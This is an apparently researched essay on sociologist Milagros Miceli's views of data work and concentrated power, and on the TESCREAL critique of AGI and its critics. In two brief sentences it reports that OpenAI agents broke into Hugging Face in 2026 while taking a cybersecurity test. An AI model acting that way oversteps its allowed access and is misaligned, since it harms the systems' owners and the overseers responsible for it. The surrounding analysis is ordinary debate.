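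Williams and Miceli (2023) were less direct a month later in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. They begin with people who speak of the "inevitable crisis" that AI will bring and others who praise it as a "new Messiah". They then set both views aside and argue that "any present or future harms" are the direct result of "deliberate human decisions" by companies seeking profit and power.

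This is the closest Miceli came in 2023 to publishing a view on catastrophe, and she shares it with Williams. They reject the idea that a crisis is inevitable, but they don't call catastrophe imaginary, and they never mention AGI, extinction or the pause letter. The people who asked for a pause also rejected the idea that a crisis is inevitable, since otherwise they would have had no reason to ask for one.

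The word "deliberate" is harder to defend. Companies decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it, so it is reasonable to trace harm back to their decisions. But a decision can lead to harm that nobody chose. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face in 2026, even if the company's carelessness made it possible. Researchers who worry about extinction mostly fear unintended outcomes like this, which the essay's wording hardly covers.

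Most of the essay is about hidden labour, including work that people don't know they are doing. An app penalises Amazon's delivery drivers for hard stops and sharp turns, and drivers flagged for infractions have to complete unpaid "homework" outside working hours. Cameras in their vans also record them. Netradyne, which makes the cameras, boasted of analysing a billion minutes of driving video, and Williams and Miceli report a suspicion that the footage also helps to build maps for self-driving cars. In Madagascar, workers on day and night shifts watch footage from "smart" security cameras that customers believe run on AI.

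They also count ordinary users as unpaid workers, for example when someone gives a ChatGPT answer a thumbs up. This stretches the idea of labour rather far, because a user can ignore the thumbs-up button without consequence, while a driver who ignores the homework may be fired.

Williams and Miceli compare contractors in the United States, who earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, with workers in Kenya, who earned less than $2 for similar tasks for the same client. The workers in Kenya also had to sort the most disturbing material. Clients often reply that $2 is fair in Kenya and that paying more would upset the local economy. Williams and Miceli answer that wages should depend on the work and the value it creates, wherever the worker lives. They don't explain how to calculate the value of one worker's labels in a model trained on labels from thousands of people, but a gap of more than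 seven to one for similar work is hard to defend by any method.

Williams and Miceli begin by complaining that the media "hardly ever" discuss the human decisions behind AI. Later they write that labour exploitation in AI supply chains had attracted significant press attention that year, 2023, and that the story was changing as a result. The pause letter and the extinction statement were both in the news that year, so by their own account coverage of data workers grew just as talk of extinction peaked. Coverage might have grown faster without that talk, but its growth is some evidence against the distraction argument, at least if the argument is that talk of extinction simply crowds out coverage of workers. Williams and Miceli had also moved on to a different complaint, that visibility is "certainly not enough" without enforceable labour standards and better pay.

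### Concentrated power

The best 2023 source for Miceli's fuller view of the danger is a Spanish-language interview in the Argentine journal *Disputas*, *Trabajadores de la inteligencia artificial* (Garabano, 2023). Garabano began by suggesting that Miceli's work moves away from utopian and dystopian visions of the future. Miceli didn't respond to that point and talked about workers.

Miceli gave two reasons to care about data workers' conditions. The first was common decency. The second was that treating them better would produce better data, which she said should matter to us even if we were bad people "like Elon Musk" and only wanted ever more sophisticated AI. She described a worker from Afghanistan, interviewed in Bulgaria in 2019, who had never heard the term "machine learning". She thought it made no sense to keep the people who produce the data so far from the people who build the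 models.

The second reason is hard to reconcile with the *Noema* essay, in which she and her co-authors expected fair treatment to slow down harmful AI. Both could be true, since well-treated workers might produce better but more expensive data. Anyone who fears rapid progress has a strong reason to care which effect is larger, but it matters much less to Miceli, who wants the workers treated well either way.

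Garabano then asked what ethics could contribute, and Miceli replied that it could not do much by itself. She called philosophy one of the most male and white disciplines, and argued that ethics, like computer science, tends to turn social problems into formal ones. She said AI ethics had narrowed to bias, fairness and transparency and did not question power, which sociologists could do better. Her criticism is reasonable for much of the research on fairness, and it continues her earlier work on bias. But it is too sweeping about ethics as a whole, because political philosophers have argued about power for centuries. The Stochastic Parrots authors, who are among the best-known people in AI ethics, had also just included concentrated power in their own list of dangers.

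She wanted people to see these problems as ones of concentrated power rather than of computation or ethics. She said Musk and Jeff Bezos had more power than many states. She also said that technology companies hold our fingerprints and detailed records of our faces, and asked, if a dictatorship got hold of that data, "where are we going to hide?" It also alarmed her that public bodies in Buenos Aires sent medical appointments over WhatsApp, which Meta owns.

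Miceli worries about severe future harms. The one she describes starts with people misusing data and doesn't require a superintelligent machine. She doesn't connect it to existential risk, though a permanent worldwide dictatorship would count under the usual definition.

Near the end she mentioned a remark she often hears, that privacy is a first-world problem and food on the table comes first. She accepted that food was urgent but suspected that the two were connected. People may be unable to put food on the table because others hold the power, she suggested, and if nobody worries about the technological future, later generations may be even less able to. Safety researchers say something very close to this when critics tell them to deal with present harms first. Her argument doesn't prove them right, because she offers a specific link between data and poverty, and they would have to supply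 one of their own. But it shows that she resists ranking urgent needs above a distant danger when she believes in that danger.

### Interviews and lectures in 2025

In June 2025 Miceli took part in an event with Alex Hanna on *The AI Con*. Two other appearances that year give a better idea of her own views, since taking part in a colleague's event doesn't mean she shares the book's arguments.

BGR's *Milagros Miceli, A World Expert In AI, Doesn't Use ChatGPT* reports that she told *National Geographic* she doesn't use ChatGPT. She works with people who helped train it, and says that the job destroyed their lives and that OpenAI never compensated them. She said using it would feel like a betrayal. She again disputed the claim that AI is autonomous, citing Amazon's technology for replacing supermarket cashiers. The system needed people to monitor it, and those jobs went to poorer countries.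 She said companies leave this out because "a fully autonomous AI" sells better.

The interview is the only known place where Miceli, speaking for herself, uses the word "distraction" about AI's dangers. She was talking about drones, which people fly for fun and armies use to kill from thousands of kilometres away. She called the horrific and the entertaining sides two faces of one coin and added, "One serves as a distraction from the other." BGR pieced the passage together from fragments, so her exact meaning is uncertain. The likeliest reading is that amusing technology distracts us from lethal technology. That is nearly the reverse of the usual distraction argument, in which frightening stories are the distraction.

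In a lecture in Buenos Aires late that year, she argued that the AI industry exploits artists by taking their work without consent, data workers by hiding and underpaying them, and natural resources by using vast amounts of water and electricity. Asia Business Daily's *The Dark Side of the AI Industry* summarises an Argentine newspaper's report of the lecture, so her words have been translated at least once. She said that a data centre creates about 150 to 200 permanent jobs, roughly as many as a large supermarket, and that the supermarket might pollute less and be more useful. Her main worry was still power, and she warned that a few companies would be able to determine what counts as true.

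She also said that AI doesn't create anything and only mixes human work into low-quality results. This is the closest she comes to a general claim about what AI can do. It was already doubtful in 2025 and is harder to defend now, but her other points don't depend on it. If anything, artists have a stronger complaint when a system trained on their work without permission turns out to be good.

### 2026

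In July 2026, AI company employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Future of Life Institute has also gone further than its 2023 letter. More than 134,000 people have signed its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The institute's language has also moved closer to Miceli's. The summary of its March 2026 *Pro-Human AI Declaration* warns of "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions" and mentions people whom AI might replace, but not those who train it.

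Miceli is not known to have commented on any of these appeals. The news from her field has been about workers speaking and organising for themselves. The Austrian radio station Ö1, which broadcast *Die Menschen hinter der KI* (2026), gave airtime to the Data Workers' Inquiry in October. On 2 December, Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* on Data Workers United, a new initiative to connect data workers around the world and support them in labour disputes. Williams, Miceli and Gebru had called for this kind of organising in 2022.

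Bender and Hanna, not Miceli, made the May 2026 podcast episode that mocked Bernie Sanders's worries about extinction. Miceli could disagree with Sanders about how autonomous AI systems are, but he has been complaining for decades, as she does, that a few rich men hold too much power.

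## How does her argument relate to TESCREAL, the critique of the ideas behind AGI?

In 2023 Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres began writing about "TESCREAL", their name for seven linked ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of AGI. Torres had spent about a decade in the movement the word describes and now considers it dangerous. DAIR's web page *The TESCREAL Bundle* is about Gebru and Torres's paper of the same name, which the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024.

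Miceli is not an author of the TESCREAL paper. The *Noema* essay she wrote with Gebru and Adrienne Williams came out before the word existed, so it doesn't show whether she accepts the idea, and neither does her job at an institute that Gebru founded. The essay does contain a short explanation of why companies want AGI, but it is quite different from the paper's.

The acronym stands for:

- **Transhumanism**: using technology to enhance human beings radically, for example by ending ageing.
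- **Extropianism**: the first organised transhumanist movement, which has mostly merged into later ones.
- **Singularitarianism**: the expectation that self-improving AI will bring change too fast for people to comprehend.
- **Cosmism**: in its modern form, the hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space.
- **Rationalism**: a community, centred on the LessWrong forum, that tries to reason better.
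- **Effective altruism**: a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible.
- **Longtermism**: the moral priority on the long-run future, which grew out of effective altruism.

### From eugenics to AGI

The historical argument starts with Francis Galton and the eugenicists who followed him, who wanted to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. By the 1990s, genetic engineering had raised the possibility of a faster method, which was to change people within a single generation. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that they see transhumanism as the link between the old eugenics and this newer kind. The link certainly existed, since Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

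The step from transhumanism to AGI depends heavily on Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI and wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. At an event transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said she had expected a subtle connection to eugenics and found a direct one in Goertzel's wish to create "post-humans". But she recalled that Goertzel hadn't been very influential in her part of the field. A direct link through him doesn't establish what motivates the people who run OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

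The evidence about funding is better. The same small circle evidently funded both companies trying to build AGI and groups warning about it. Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter. Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist and cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic. Gebru and Torres also name Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others, and estimate that this group has contributed tens of billions of dollars to the TESCREAL bundle.

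Gebru and Torres also argue that the prejudices of the old eugenicists survive. Torres gives several examples in a Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once wrote to an Extropian mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people. He later apologised for a slur in the message but, Torres writes, not for the claim. Leaders in effective altruism reportedly tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120. In their paper's abstract, Gebru and Torres go further and say that such attitudes result in AI systems that harm marginalised groups. This is harder to show, because a model trained on text from the web can absorb prejudices from that text, whoever builds it.

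The TESCREAL paper's claim about safety is the one closest to the *Noema* essay, in which Williams, Miceli and Gebru had written that talk of sentient machines distracts people from holding companies to account. According to Jaiswal, the paper argues that companies can also use the language of safety to avoid accountability, presenting themselves as humanity's guardians while they release unsafe products and gather power. Gebru's example at the Truthdig event was OpenAI, which told the US Congress that AI needed regulation, then said it might have to leave the European Union when the EU moved to regulate AI. That is good evidence that OpenAI was inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the company's stated fears were insincere, since a firm can want regulation and still dislike a particular law.

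### Can anyone test a system with no defined purpose?

The paper also makes an engineering objection that doesn't depend on the history. According to the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application but can't properly test an undefined one for safety. Someone testing software that reads X-rays knows what inputs to expect, what the right answers are and how many mistakes a hospital can tolerate, but nobody can specify these things for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

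The companies' definitions of AGI don't help much. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition states a commercial ambition without specifying what AGI is.

This is the strongest part of the paper, though it proves less than Gebru and Torres want. Testers can look for particular dangers without knowing every possible use, as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute do. They learn something important if a model helps with a cyberattack, but much less if it doesn't, because it may still do something they never thought to check. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test at the time.

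Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead of AGI. Many people who fear extinction from AI would agree with much of this. The pause letter asked labs to make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which is very difficult if nobody can say what the systems are for.

### Ideology or wages?

The economic explanation takes up only a few lines of the *Noema* essay. Williams and colleagues write that large technology companies want machines that could take over every human task and spare them the "salaries, benefits or other costs" of a human workforce. They call this the "corporate executives' utopia". On this account, a company can want AGI just to cut staff costs, without holding any theory of humanity's future.

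Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits but calls the profit motive "only part of the picture". Both explanations can be true, and they seem to fit different periods. When DeepMind and OpenAI began, many AI researchers regarded talk of AGI as eccentric and any profit was a long way off, so some early backers' belief that AGI would transform humanity's future helps explain their support. Once Microsoft was paying for OpenAI's work, commercial motives were enough to explain it. Even if every longtermist left the industry, its largest companies would still want to automate work that they now pay people to do.

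Sometimes the two motives are hard to separate. Torres cites *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, suggests that AGI could keep the economy growing by replacing human workers, including researchers. A longtermist and a finance director could both want AGI for different reasons. Gebru's account of Musk also emphasizes rivalry more than belief. She says Musk predicts an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading AGI company, and then starts his own company.

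Both explanations also address data workers, but Gebru, not Miceli, connected them to TESCREAL. When a member of the Truthdig audience asked about the "vast underclass" that feeds data into AI, Gebru described a Kenyan worker who filtered ChatGPT's outputs for five months and who said he had lost his family because of the job's effect on his mental state. She said that from a cosmic point of view, such harms are "just blips on the way to utopia".

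The reasoning she had in mind multiplies a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction by a huge number of future lives. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, reducing the risk of extinction by one chance in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives on average, which is hundreds of millions of times the 1.3 billion people now living in severe poverty. By this reasoning, almost nothing that happens to a worker in Nairobi matters much in comparison. The Stochastic Parrots authors were criticizing this kind of thinking in their 2023 statement, which called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the actual harms of today's AI systems.

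"Ignores" is too strong for the movement as a whole, since large funders in effective altruism also support charities for people alive now. There is also no evidence that anyone at OpenAI used this arithmetic to set wages in Kenya. The clients in Miceli and Posada's study wanted cheap labels for faces and street scenes, which had little to do with AGI. The economic explanation therefore accounts for most of the conditions Miceli studies, and TESCREAL at most explains why some executives accept them easily.

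### AI Now on corporate power

The AI Now Institute develops an economic account at greater length in *Artificial Power*, which describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". In a chapter on AGI, the institute argues that the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for chips and data centres, which favours the few companies that already control them. That promise also gives governments an excuse to wait. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for instance, has played down the climate impact of data centres by arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change.

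In the *Noema* essay, Williams, Miceli and Gebru describe what companies would gain from AGI itself, while AI Now describes what they gain from the *prospect* of AGI, whether or not it arrives. According to AI Now, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, which combined both kinds of gain.

AI Now thinks warnings about extinction, like promises of abundance, make AI products look powerful and encourage an arms race with China. The chapter gives little evidence for this, and a warning can also lead to regulation. The chapter's scepticism about the technology is also out of date. It relies on a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and it compares the boom to a failed billion-dollar computing programme of the Reagan years. AI has since improved far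 too much for that comparison to be reassuring. But the chapter's main argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, since AI Now also notes that reaching AGI would concentrate power further.

The chapter also criticizes stories about AGI for treating workers as "collateral damage" rather than as people with expertise in their own jobs. This criticism is very close to the thinking behind the Data Workers' Inquiry.

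### Do the seven ideologies belong together?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk* magazine, Ozy Brennan concedes that the acronym can be helpful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen considers developing AI a moral obligation. Yet both assume that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about policy but both believe in elections.

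Brennan argues that critics, mainly Torres, mistake this shared background for a single creed. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* adds that some of them don't seek utopia and mainly want to prevent extreme suffering. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the acronym from the left in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, which reproduces Wikipedia's article, they too object that the acronym lumps together movements that contradict one another.

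Torres had partly anticipated this in the 2023 Truthdig article, which compares the ideologies to suburbs that have grown into one another, with overlapping populations and no clear borders. The paper also acknowledges that not everyone working on AGI holds these views. Both points are fair, but Torres's definitions undermine them. The article first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. The second definition includes many people who would say the first does not describe them.

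The TESCREAL label explains less as it becomes broader. A defender of the term quoted in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym read this*, a LessWrong discussion, says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. If that were true, transhumanism couldn't explain why some companies there pursue AGI and others sell advertising. The label doesn't predict policy positions well either. According to Brennan, Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, which puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky than to many other critics of TESCREAL.

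The scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are also difficult to fit into the bundle. Gebru acknowledges that they were not part of it before they began warning about extinction. She points to their contacts, including Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who spoke to Bengio. Those conversations may have mattered, but both men had spent decades on neural networks and may simply have changed their minds when the networks improved.

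An idea's origin also doesn't settle whether it is true. Galton pioneered the statistical study of correlation too, and nobody proposes to give that up. The paper partly answers this objection by addressing attitudes that persist today as well as the ideas' ancestry. Those attitudes are a good reason to examine how AGI's supporters talk about intelligence and whose interests they overlook, but they aren't evidence about whether an advanced AI system could escape human control.

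### Which objections affect Miceli's argument?

Most of these objections don't apply to the *Noema* essay. It doesn't group the seven movements together or mention eugenics, so someone can think TESCREAL is bad history and still accept all of the essay's claims about wages.

As with the point about origins, though, companies may profit from talk of superintelligence, but that doesn't make the talk false, any more than a lock maker's profits show that burglars don't exist. Williams, Miceli and Gebru therefore needed other reasons for saying that superintelligent machines were far from reality, and those reasons have weakened since 2022.

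Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree less about ethics than about facts, above all how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe within a few decades. The same applies to the *Noema* essay. Miceli and her co-authors could hold the same values as someone who fears extinction and still set different priorities, because they expect different things from AI.

Hughes and Sennesh also use the distraction argument. The topics listed for their appearance on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) suggest that worrying about transhumanism in the future is a mistake while today's technologies still need attention. Critics of TESCREAL who spend their time on space colonies and uploaded minds are open to the same complaint they make about others.

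Gebru's proposals at the Truthdig event were much more practical, and a transhumanist could support all of them. She wanted existing regulators to require companies to disclose their training data and get consent before using people's work, and to make it harder for companies to exploit labour.
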